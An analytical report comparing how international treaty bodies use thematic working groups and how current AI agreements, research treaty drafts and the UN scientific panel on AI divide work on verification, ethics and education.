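# Thematic working groups in international AI treaty bodies: structure, division of labour and outputs

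## What a thematic working group is and where it sits in a treaty body

A thematic working group is a group that a larger international body assigns to study one subject, such as how to detect cheating on a weapons ban or which pesticides to prohibit. The group reports back, and the larger body keeps the power to decide. States have set up such groups under agreements on weapons, pollution, wildlife and human rights. The diplomats who run an agreement seldom have all the technical knowledge it requires, and that knowledge is hard to acquire in a meeting of delegations from nearly every country.

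In July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Researchers have also drafted stricter texts, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Anyone who wants an AI agreement to cover verification, ethics and education has to decide how to divide that work, and most of the experience with doing so comes from older agreements.

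### The organs of a treaty body

A treaty body is any organ that states set up, by or under an agreement, to run that agreement. The most powerful is usually the conference of the parties, the meeting of all the states that have joined. Rioseco's *Conferences of the Parties beyond international environmental law* traces the name to the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species and counts at least ten newer conferences outside environmental law, in fields from corruption to cluster munitions. Some have other names, such as Meeting of the States Parties. The conference reviews how the agreement is working, creates smaller bodies and takes the main decisions.

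The conference typically meets once a year or once every two years, so another body has to oversee the agreement between meetings. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention assigns this job to an executive council of 41 states, which the conference elects for two years. Each region has a quota of seats, and part of each quota goes, as a rule, to the states with the largest chemical industries. The council supervises the staff and can decide matters of substance with the votes of two-thirds of its members.

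Environmental agreements tend to have a lighter body, a bureau of elected officers. The Institut de Droit International (2023), a learned society of international lawyers, describes bureaus that may act for the conference between its meetings. The climate convention's bureau has eleven officers, and ecbi (2025), a training initiative for climate negotiators, lists their work as managing the process and assisting the conference's president. This is a much weaker role than that of a council with authority to take up a suspected breach.

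The secretariat is the treaty body's permanent paid staff. It prepares meetings and documents, and under a few agreements, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, it also employs inspectors. Its staff may not take instructions from any government.

Thematic working groups are subsidiary bodies, which sit below these organs. A subsidiary body can have smaller groups under it. For example, the Convention on Biological Diversity has a large standing body for scientific advice, open to all parties, which draws on small temporary groups of experts.

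### How a question travels

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Subsidiary Body on Scientific, Technical and Technological Advice (SBSTTA)* describes in unusual detail how an assessment is produced. If the parties want an assessment of invasive species, for example, the conference mandates it. The secretariat invites scientists to send evidence and drafts a background paper, sometimes with a consultant's help. A small expert group then reviews the paper, looks for gaps and revises it using other published work. Outside reviewers, including governments, may comment. The standing scientific body draws conclusions and sends a recommendation to the conference, which makes a decision. The secretariat then publishes the assessment for governments to use if they choose.

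Others choose the question, the experts study it once, and a body of government representatives reviews their findings before the conference sees them. A working group may therefore have done its job well even if its advice is not taken up.

Suspected violations are handled differently. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, secretariat staff who have doubts about a state's compliance first try to resolve them with that state. If they can't, they must inform the executive council. The council consults the state and can ask it to correct the problem by a deadline. It can also inform all the other parties, or refer the case to the conference with recommended measures. In particularly grave and urgent cases, the council takes the case directly to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council. Advisory groups have no fixed role in this process. They may have recommended the inspectors'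 method, but they do not rule on the case.

### Telling a working group from its neighbours

The temporary expert groups of the Convention on Biological Diversity are close to a pure example of a thematic working group. Each works on one priority issue and has at most fifteen experts nominated by the parties, plus an equal or smaller number from relevant organisations. The secretariat chooses them from the nominations in consultation with the bureau of the convention's scientific body. The groups' reports normally go out for peer review and are not binding.

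Unlike a working group, a secretariat division carries out work. The inspectorate of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, is a unit of the secretariat under its director-general. A working group might recommend a better way to take samples, but the inspectors take them and would continue to do so without the group.

A working group is much harder to distinguish from a negotiating committee, which drafts binding text, because the two can have the same name and the same participants. For example, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts. According to the UN disarmament office's web page *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*, every party is a member, and other states, civil society and academics may attend. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons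 treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states proposed a further expert group, which would meet for twenty-five days in 2027 and be required to submit a draft protocol. That requirement would make the new group a negotiating committee.

Groups also move from advising to negotiating with no change of mandate. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, observe that groups of governmental experts formally advise the UN Secretary-General but have increasingly worked as negotiating forums, partly because the formal negotiating forums are deadlocked. In some cases one expert's objection was enough to prevent a substantive report. Diplomats often reuse wording already adopted by consensus without renegotiating it, so a government has reason to treat even an advisory paragraph as a future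 commitment.

Under the convention on the diversity of cultural expressions, a committee drafts operational guidelines and the conference approves them. Rioseco argues that decisions of this kind, though informal, set standards that states must meet to comply with the treaty. If that is right, the people who draft guidelines have considerable influence over the law even though they can't make it themselves.

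### Who sits on the group

Membership comes in four kinds: government delegates, experts in a personal capacity, secretariat staff, and mixtures of these.

Government delegates bring political weight. The panel behind the United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007) consisted of fifteen serving officials and one law professor. Much of its technical knowledge came from three consultants and many invited inspectors and analysts. The panel failed to agree on a text during its three sessions in 2006, and its members then exchanged drafts and telephone calls for another ten months. They produced 21 generic recommendations, and the Secretary-General conceded in the foreword that these offered no specific solutions. But experts from the United States, Russia and China had accepted every line, and a group of academics could not have secured that agreement.

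Experts who serve in a personal capacity do not represent a government or employer. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for a scientific advisory board of this kind, whose members the director-general appoints for their expertise after consulting the parties. Such a board can give unwelcome advice, but no government has to regard that advice as its own.

These experts' independence depends on who chooses them. States nominate and elect the members of the UN's human rights committees, who are then supposed to act independently. Research described in Maastricht University's *When states elect the experts* found the elections highly politicised. Britain advertises the posts in newspapers, while some other governments choose less openly and at times nominate people close to them. Yet most of those involved judged the committees' overall expertise and independence satisfactory, largely because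 deciding by consensus filters out one member's biased recommendations. This is evidence of the committees' reputation among insiders, who have some reason to think well of them. Length of service may also matter. *Experts' active representation in the UN treaty bodies* cites research which found that experts selected and paid by an organisation itself became more independent of states the longer they served, and asks whether the same holds under other methods of appointment.

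Requiring consensus can therefore restrain a partisan member in a group of independent experts, but it gives such a member a veto in a group of government delegates.

Secretariat staff provide continuity, work full time and have a duty of neutrality, and they can handle confidential data that states would not show to an outside professor. Their expertise is limited to what the organisation can afford to hire. They also answer to the states whose conduct they might have to criticise, so a staff-only group has little political influence and is best suited to routine technical work.

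Mixed groups are meant to combine expertise with political weight. Under the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), a subordinate group may include both state representatives and independent experts. The experts can try to persuade the state representatives but have no vote. The group does not vote on matters of substance, but makes a unanimous recommendation or, failing that, a majority one that records the dissents. However, outsiders may struggle to tell whether a mixed group's text reflects the views of the states or the experts.

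### Seven features for comparing groups

The Council of Europe requires every committee to have written terms of reference, which include its tasks and completion date, composition, members' qualifications, working methods, and budget and staff. This list is a sensible start for comparing groups anywhere. Listing the decision rule and the recipient of the group's work separately gives seven features. The table applies them to the committee that assesses long-lasting toxic chemicals for a global ban. The parties to the Stockholm Convention created that committee in 2005 through decision *SC-1/7*.

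| Feature | What to ask | The Stockholm chemicals committee |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the mandate | Who created the group, and under what power? | The conference of the parties, under an article of the convention |
| Membership | Who sits on it, and who chose them? | 31 experts in chemical assessment or management; governments designate them by region and the conference appoints them |
| Decision rule | What happens when members disagree? | Members may vote; recommendations carry reasons and any dissenting views |
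| Output | What does it deliver? | Risk profiles, evaluations of control measures, and recommendations to list chemicals |
| Recipient | Who acts on it? | The conference of the parties |
| Lifetime | When does it end? | No end date; members serve four years, for at most two consecutive terms |
| Funding | Who pays? | Travel and daily allowance for members and invited experts from developing countries and economies in transition |

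The source of a working group's mandate can delay its work. Before the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the current rules for their scientific body, a conference document noted that the drafts left unclear whether that body could create expert groups itself or had to wait for the conference to ask. Because the conference meets every second year, waiting could mean a long delay.

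Decision rules vary, and some bodies that seek consensus can also vote. Ebo and Prizeman explain that consensus means no state formally objects, which is a weaker condition than agreement. In July 2025, for example, the United States let a UN working group on digital security adopt its final report and then dissociated itself from four paragraphs. If the conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours to seek a compromise, after which two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. Kohler, in *Science Advice and Global Environmental Governance*, recounts a series of votes by members of the Stockholm committee on whether to ban the pesticide endosulfan. Voting prevents a single objector from blocking a decision, but it somewhat weakens the idea that the committee is reporting what the science shows.

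Money is rarely the largest obstacle for a small group. The Convention on Biological Diversity put the cost of one expert meeting, with twelve participants from developing countries and economies in transition, at 40,000 to 60,000 dollars in 2000s prices. But the choice of whom to fund affects who attends. If a group pays only for experts from poorer countries, the others need an employer willing to release them and pay their fare, and that employer may be a company with a stake in the result.

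### Verification, ethics and education under an AI agreement

Verification is the collection and assessment of evidence on whether parties keep an agreement. A United Nations document divides it into monitoring what the parties do, analysing the results technically, and judging whether a party has complied. A working group could help with the monitoring and the analysis. The judgement is political as well as technical, and in the chemical weapons model the council and the conference make it. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, argues that a verification system needs technical experts to make it feasible and diplomats to negotiate it.

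The 2007 United Nations panel warned that breaches involving dual-use goods, which have both permitted and forbidden uses, may be impossible to detect or to confirm as illicit. AI chips are a clear example, since the same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one. A typical task for a verification group would be to work out how inspectors could tell, without seeing a company's code, whether a data centre had trained a model above an agreed size.

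An ethics working group works out what parties should do, or refrain from doing, where the agreement gives only a general principle. It might draft guidelines on which decisions about a person, such as refusing asylum, officials may never leave to an AI system alone. The conference would then adopt the guidelines, amend them or take no action. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, has a category for such work, called political consensus-building and norm-setting, and its examples include three UNESCO declarations on genetics and bioethics. More measurement will not settle most ethical disagreements, so the choice of members matters even more in an ethics group than in a verification group.

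Education has the least prior work to draw on of the three. None of the seven institutional models in the Institute for Law & AI review has it as a main function. It is also not among the four functions of AI governance in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which are scientific understanding, common standards, shared benefits and collective security. Existing treaty bodies do teach, mostly to help governments take part in the treaty's work. The Stockholm Convention's *Supporting Effective Participation in the Work of the POPRC* describes workshops and a handbook that prepare governments to supply information on chemicals and comment on the committee's drafts. Under an AI agreement, education would mean teaching officials, engineers and the public what the agreement requires and enough about the technology to follow it.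 One task for the group would be to write a course for the civil servants who have to declare their country's large data centres, since many of them will never have been inside one.

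## What the signed and drafted AI agreements provide for

No AI agreement that states have signed sets up separate expert groups on verification, ethics and education. The Council of Europe used three working groups to prepare its convention on AI, but their work ended before governments began writing the text. The founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organisation leaves members to create groups later. Treaties drafted by researchers, which no government has adopted, divide the work in more detail. In the most detailed of these drafts, the specialists are permanent staff who would both advise on checks and carry them out.

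### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), an organisation of 46 European states that works mainly on human rights, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024. States outside Europe can also join the convention. Work on it began in 2019, when the member governments created a temporary committee, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), to assess whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain.

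CAHAI split its work among three working groups. A policy development group contributed to a feasibility study and looked at practical tools such as impact assessment. A consultation and outreach group collected views from companies, researchers, public bodies and civil society. A legal frameworks group worked out which provisions a treaty might include. CAHAI adopted the study at the end of 2020 and a list of possible treaty elements a year later, and then its mandate expired.

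The three groups split the work by type of task, so all of them had to deal with ethics to some extent and none had to become expert in, say, data centres. That is sensible for a committee with about two years to answer one question. It would work less well for a treaty body that has to run an agreement for decades, because a hard verification problem would pass through three groups in which few members understood it.

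A successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, negotiated the convention from 2022 to 2024. Governments were its members, and companies and civil society groups attended as observers. In early 2023 the committee moved the drafting into a smaller group open only to states that might join, which excluded the observers while governments negotiated the wording. Different bodies therefore handled advice and negotiation at different times, whereas in the talks on autonomous weapons one expert group has moved between the two.

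CAHAI's work on impact assessment led to HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks that an AI system poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The successor committee adopted it in November 2024. The assessor first studies the system and where it will be used, to decide whether it needs closer examination. The assessor then consults the people the system may affect, and grades each possible harm by how serious and likely it is, how many people it would affect and how far it could be reversed. The last step is a plan to reduce the harms. Parties to the convention must have some procedure for finding and limiting risks, but they don't have to use HUDERIA.

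The convention sets up a conference of the parties but no expert body beneath it. The conference can discuss how the convention is working, make recommendations on its interpretation and consider amendments. It can also propose ways of bringing in expertise, which it submits to the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's governing body. A thematic working group would probably have to begin as one of these proposals. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private companies. There are no inspectors, so the conference depends on what governments choose to report.

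Article 20, on digital literacy and skills, is closer to an education mandate than anything in the other agreements and drafts. Parties must promote adequate digital literacy in all parts of the population, and expert skills among the people responsible for identifying and reducing AI risks. Each state has this duty separately, and the convention has no body to write a course or compare what different countries teach.

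Few of these arrangements seem to have started. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In June 2025, the European Commission proposed that the European Union become a party (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). Magliveras (2026) wrote in August 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the convention and none had ratified it. If that is still true, the conference has never met and no state is required to report to it.

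### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members.

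At first, outsiders could learn little about the organisation's structure. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, said the founding document was not yet public. The official summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers the organisation's aims, seat and signatories but names no organs. Magliveras gives the fullest account, citing the agreement article by article.

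According to that account, there are two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council makes decisions at plenary sessions of all member states, so it is in effect a conference of the parties. The agreement does not provide for a smaller executive council to supervise the Secretariat between sessions. Articles 5 and 6 let the Council establish subsidiary bodies as necessary, but the agreement names none.

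The Council almost certainly has no committees yet, because it will not exist until three states have ratified the agreement. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November that China was the first to approve it.

The low bar for entry into force matters for any future working groups because a handful of early members could adopt the rules of procedure and set up the first committees, and every state that joined later would inherit them. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. The Council tries to reach consensus, but if every effort fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would be a quorum, and 18 of those could carry a decision. With three members, two would be a quorum. Magliveras warns that a single vote could then be enough, although that would be true only if the other member present abstained.

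The agreement's list of functions gives some idea of what those committees would do. Working only in the civilian field, the organisation is to match supply and demand for AI among its members, help them build capacity, coordinate their strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and support open-source development. Committees on capacity building and on standards would fit these functions well. Capacity building could easily include courses for officials and engineers. An ethics committee would also have some basis, because one of the organisation's purposes is to promote ethical and trustworthy AI. A verification group would have no basis in the listed functions, because none of them involves checking what members do.

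How the organisation pays for its groups could affect their independence. Member states will contribute according to the classes that the Universal Postal Union uses for its own budget, and the Council may adjust these contributions for a country's level of development. The organisation may also take money from companies and individuals and earn revenue from cooperative projects. The Council has to approve each outside contribution, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. That safeguard is rather general. A chip maker that paid for a committee on technical standards could influence which experts could afford to attend without distorting those purposes.

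Magliveras suggests that the organisation could in time produce binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty, which neither the UN's scientific panel on AI nor its intergovernmental dialogue can do. This is possible, but the functions in the agreement are mostly coordination and sharing, and no state has yet said it would accept binding decisions from the Council.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

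The United States and China, where companies develop most of the strongest AI models, have no joint treaty body. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

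Neither government is known to have attached expert groups to the dialogue. An incident channel can work without them for a while, since it mainly requires someone to answer the phone, but agreed limits would require people on both sides who could judge whether a limit was measurable and whether the other side was keeping to it.

### The superintelligence drafts

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, propose such limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would ban training AI models with more than a fixed amount of computing, and restrict research that leads towards AI capable of destroying humanity. It would last until the danger had passed, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not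 exist today.

The agreement would create a coalition with two organs. The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others. It would set policy, adopt the budget, approve short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, and appoint a director-general for a four-year term. It could invite selected other parties to join its debates and could show them sensitive information, but they would have no vote.

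The director-general would head the Coalition Technical Body, a secretariat with unusually large powers. It would start with seven divisions. One would track AI chips and oversee their manufacture, and another would check what owners use the chips for. A third would handle the restrictions on research, a fourth would combine information from different sources, and a fifth would carry out technical reviews. One of the remaining two would handle the budget and administration, and the other would handle legal questions and compliance.

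The director-general could quickly create a useful division or disband an awkward one without asking the Council. These divisions are therefore much less secure than a working group with a written mandate from a conference.

None of the seven is for ethics or education. Scher and colleagues don't discuss the omission, but two of their general remarks partly explain it. They want to centralise only the few functions that must be, such as maintaining the limits on AI development, and they expect that in practice several agreements would share the work their draft puts into one. Ethics and education could then be left to each state or to another body.

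This is reasonable for education, at least at first. It is harder to accept for ethics, because the Technical Body would make many decisions that are partly ethical. It would keep a list of permitted AI methods, propose where forbidden research begins, and authorise exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Under the draft, the director-general decides how much medical benefit justifies how much added risk, and the Council can overrule that decision. The draft's conditions for ending the ban raise the same difficulty. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders may want progress on unemployment and the concentration of power before they lift it, and it is not obvious which of the seven divisions would assess that progress.

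An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a more conventional structure. It appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a warning that its writers were neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Article III would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of the parties, a larger council and a technical secretariat. The secretariat has the same seven divisions, but much else differs.

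| | Earlier draft: the Agency | Later draft: the Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting of all parties | At least once a year, one vote each; sets policy, adopts the budget and elects council members | No such organ |
| Council | 15 seats: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Ordinary council decisions | Majority | Consensus |
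| Approval of a challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Medium-sized training runs | Approved if the Agency does not respond within 30 days, though it can extend the period | Forbidden until US and Chinese inspectors on site approve in writing |
| Information about declared runs | Stays inside the Agency unless it finds a violation | Goes to the United States and China |
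| Who pays | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's | Members of the council |

The most important change is that the later draft's voting rule would let the United States and China each block inspections of their own sites. Under the earlier draft, eight of the fifteen council members could send inspectors into either country against its will. The new rule looks like a large gap in an agreement meant to prevent secret projects.

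Scher and colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China would rely on the coalition for assurance. Each would keep monitoring the other with its own intelligence services, while the Technical Body would coordinate and share information. This gives each country grounds for confidence while limiting its autonomy as little as possible. They also argue that powerful states will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests, so the voting rules should reflect who has power. Limiting the number of states that must consent to a change also keeps the agreement flexible.

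The argument is fairly persuasive for the two leading powers but much weaker for the other parties. Most of them do not have intelligence services that could find a hidden data centre in another country, and the later draft removes the one organ in which they had a vote. Scher and colleagues compare their council to the board of governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which supervises nuclear inspections. The comparison is loose because that board has 35 members and can outvote any one of them.

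Article III of the earlier draft also invited voluntary contributions for capacity building, good practices and joint activities, modelled on the support centres that states run for nuclear security. The later draft's funding clause contains nothing similar.

### Independent groups and safety institutes

Other proposals put the expert work outside the secretariat. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) proposes a Global AI Treaty Organisation (GAITO). Its first, narrow purpose would be to prevent a global catastrophe caused by AI. States would agree on basic safety requirements in broad terms, and independent working groups would turn these into technical standards and keep the standards up to date. Governments, large AI companies, research institutes and civil society organisations would all be members.

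Bayer supports this by pointing to the record of bodies such as the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards. Bayer argues that such bodies cooperate well because they avoid the subject of values, and that companies agree faster than hostile governments do. GAITO would therefore not mention human rights or constitutional principles. Membership would also bring corporate lobbying into a process that others could observe.

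The analogy with plug and wireless standards is imperfect. Companies usually agree on those standards because compatible equipment increases each company's sales, but a safety standard for the most advanced AI would require some companies to give up or delay a profitable product. Bayer recognises that even the aim of avoiding catastrophe conflicts with immediate profit. The independence of the working groups would then depend on who appointed their members, which the proposal does not specify.

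GAITO would still have basic ethical standards, which governments could veto. Companies that provide the interfaces through which other software uses advanced AI would sign contracts promising to uphold these standards. A company that broke its promise could lose access to the system, and states would handle enforcement. Bayer does not propose an ethics group, although one would have plenty to do.

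*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that relies on AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have already set up to test advanced models. The institutes would set the amount of computing above which a model needs oversight, and revise it as methods improve. They would test every model above that threshold during its development. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that its developer paused work. Accredited private firms could audit developers' security and management.

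This gives expert findings much more force than they have in most treaty bodies, where experts report and a political body decides what to do. Here the experts' judgement triggers the obligation without a vote by a conference or council. States remain responsible for enforcement, so a government could still fail to act, but it would then be breaking the treaty.

Much depends on the quality of the tests, and the British institute has said that evaluations can't currently certify that a system is safe, a statement Scholefield and colleagues quote themselves. Their proposed treaty tries to deal with this by requiring the developer to convince the institutes that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The institutes may demand a structured argument to that effect, known as a safety case. But the duty to pause applies when institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. If an institute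 has seen no proof of either danger or safety, neither condition is met, and with present methods that may be the normal situation. The drafters of a real treaty would have to decide whether the duty to pause applies in such cases.

The institutes may also be able to test only models developed in their own countries, because the most revealing tests require access to a company's secrets. Each would then have to accept the others' results. China has no single official institute, but researchers have found five Chinese organisations that together do similar work. The proposal includes no procedure for handling a disagreement between, say, American and Chinese testers about an American model.

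Like the superintelligence drafts, the treaty has no ethics or education group. Scholefield and colleagues deliberately leave out the effects of AI on jobs, inequality and the environment, which removes many of the questions an ethics group would study.

### Speed, trust and vetoes

One argument for giving experts so much power is that AI advances faster than conferences can respond. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a conference set a limit and met again two years later, training within that limit could by then achieve what would have taken nine times as much computing when the limit was set. Proposals for revising such limits, as reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, range from a yearly meeting of states in Geneva to a revision every couple of months.

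Both superintelligence drafts let the director-general change the computing limits or the boundaries of forbidden research immediately in urgent cases. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The earlier draft combines this power with a yearly conference and a fifteen-member council, so speed can't be the main reason the later draft abolishes the conference. The better explanation for its two-member council is that the United States and China would not let other states outvote them.

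Writing standards involves the same trade-off. Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion that safety institutes write standards themselves because they would be quicker than the established international committees, though other countries might regard the result as less legitimate. They conclude that some of this work may have to be done outside those committees to save time. However, writing a standard quickly is of limited use if states that did not help write it ignore it.

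The agreements also differ in whose reports they rely on. The Council of Europe convention relies on governments to report honestly on their own conduct, which is tolerable when the worst outcome of a false report is an unlawful algorithm in one country's welfare office. The later superintelligence draft assumes that the United States and China will not believe each other, so it has inspectors from both present before a medium-sized training run begins. Under the conditional treaty, each country would have to trust the other's scientists. That may be realistic for allies such as Britain and the United States, whose institutes have tested models together, but there is little sign yet that the United States and China would accept each other's results.

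A veto can stop AI development or let it continue, depending on what happens by default when the countries disagree. In the later superintelligence draft, a medium-sized training run can't start without approval from both countries' inspectors, so either country can stop it. But when the director-general tightens a limit in an emergency, the stricter limit expires after thirty days unless both countries support it, so either country can let development go ahead. The default is therefore cautious for individual runs but not for emergency limits, which seems the wrong way round if the danger comes from a sudden discovery that makes the old limits obsolete. Keeping an emergency limit in force until the council agreed to remove it would be a simple fix, but each country would then fear that the director-general could freeze its industry indefinitely, and would care much more about who held the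 post.

Under GAITO, governments could veto ethical standards but not technical ones, which would come from the independent groups. Governments would have a strong reason to call a question ethical whenever they disliked the likely answer, and companies would have an equally strong reason to call it technical. Some questions are plainly both, such as whether an AI system may act without a person's approval.

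## The UN scientific panel on AI and its seven working groups

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who summarise research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI for governments. The United Nations General Assembly created it by resolution in August 2025. No treaty binds states to the panel's findings, and its members don't negotiate or inspect anything. But they have already done work that the signed AI agreements leave for later, dividing the subject of AI among small groups of experts in the spring of 2026 and publishing a report four months after their first meeting.

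### The clause on working groups

The first full text of the resolution, the zero draft of March 2025, proposed an Expert Committee of twenty members appointed by the Secretary-General and an Advisory Committee of forty elected by the General Assembly. Under paragraph 9, the Expert Committee would define the research areas, establish working groups, appoint one of its own members to chair each group, and decide which members of the two committees joined which group. The Secretary-General's appointees would therefore have controlled the division of labour. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents business, reproduced the draft with comments. It accepted this arrangement but wanted all sectors to have equitable representation in the groups.

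By revision 2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, negotiators had replaced the two committees with a single panel of forty and dropped the clause on working groups. The draft does not explain why, but perhaps they assumed that the panel could organise itself without explicit permission. Revision 4, which the United Nations produced in July, restored a much shorter version of the clause. The panel could now set up working groups "as needed" and consult outside experts informally. Revision 4 also required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, whereas revision 2 had only encouraged them to.

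Both provisions remained in the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325. It has detailed rules on who may join the panel. For example, no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. It has almost nothing on the working groups, and does not specify their number, subjects, chairs or voting rule.

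That probably made the resolution easier to adopt, because governments did not have to agree on which subjects deserved a group. The clause also makes clear that the AI panel can create working groups itself, whereas the parties to the biodiversity convention were unsure whether their scientific body could create expert groups. The panel can also merge or close its groups. The disadvantage is that no government is committed to any particular group, so a subject that loses its group has no written mandate to support it.

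### A proposal for four fixed groups

While diplomats were still working from the zero draft, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) urged them to name the groups in the resolution itself. The paper, from an AI governance programme at the University of Oxford, proposed four: AI capabilities and risks, the impacts of AI on the economy and society, access to AI, and AI for sustainable development. Each would have 15 to 20 outside experts serving for two years, a chair from the Expert Committee, and a vice-chair from an established organisation. For example, UNESCO might support the group on impacts, and Britain's AI safety institute the one on risks.

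The groups would meet every two weeks. Each would publish a report and then an update six months later, and the Expert Committee would combine these into the panel's annual report. A group's chair could also issue a shorter report on an urgent topic.

Morse and colleagues wanted the working groups to reach consensus, with a norm of including every credible position. The Expert Committee could approve a group's report by a two-thirds majority but would need consensus on the annual report. A council of 40 member states would then consider the annual report and could approve it by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. The same majority, 27 states in a full council, could also rewrite the experts' text, while a single dissenting state could only add a footnote.

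Morse and colleagues defended this by arguing that governments would pay more attention to a report they had approved. They also thought a two-thirds rule would be faster than the consensus among governments that the UN's climate panel requires, and AI changes too quickly for slow approval. Both points are reasonable, but a report that governments can amend is weaker evidence of what scientists think, and readers would have trouble telling which sentences the council had changed. The General Assembly's final design has no such council.

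The proposal's other advantage was that four groups of outside experts plus the committee would have provided between 75 and 100 people. Under the resolution, the same 40 people have to do the research summaries, drafting and final editing. Institutional vice-chairs would also have kept some experience in a group if its members left, and Morse and colleagues thought some might leave after a short time because of the workload.

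### What the members built

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

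The co-chairs described the panel's structure to the General Assembly on 19 June. The main record is a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Bengio explained that the whole panel had chosen seven themes for their relevance to policy. They are:

- the science of AI, its progress and where it is heading
- uses of AI in society, from research and healthcare to schools and farming
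- effects on the economy
- security, wider systems and the environment
- democracy, human rights and the quality of information
- how people and cultures flourish, personal autonomy and the safety of children
- how to manage and govern AI and make it reliable

Members ranked the groups and chose the one where they thought their expertise would be most useful. Each group had a volunteer facilitator rather than an appointed chair. The facilitator kept the work on schedule, circulated drafts and raised problems at a weekly meeting of the whole panel. Facilitators had no extra say in the discussions, and another member often presented the group's work. Under the zero draft, the chairs would have come from a committee that also oversaw every output.

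The members also agreed unanimously that any member could read any group's drafts, attend its meetings and follow its decisions. An economist who thought the security group had exaggerated a risk could object before the text was finished. In most of the committees described earlier, members of the parent body see a group's work only when it reports.

The editorial group was added late, after discussions at a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, when the members realised they had less than three months left. It included at least one volunteer from each working group, and any other member could attend. It met weekly, handled urgent editorial decisions and looked for tasks that no working group was covering. A resolution that fixed the structure in advance would probably have left it out, because the need for it became clear only once seven groups were writing one report.

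If each of the forty members joined one of the seven groups, there were five or six people per group. Bengio said members usually had two or three meetings a week, with their working group, the full panel and, for some, the editorial group. Over about three months, that would be between 25 and 40 online meetings for each member, on top of their ordinary jobs. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists a total of over 60 virtual meetings and one in person. If all seven groups and the full panel had met weekly, they would have reached 60 meetings in less than eight weeks, so either the groups did not meet every week from the start or the total leaves out some of their meetings.

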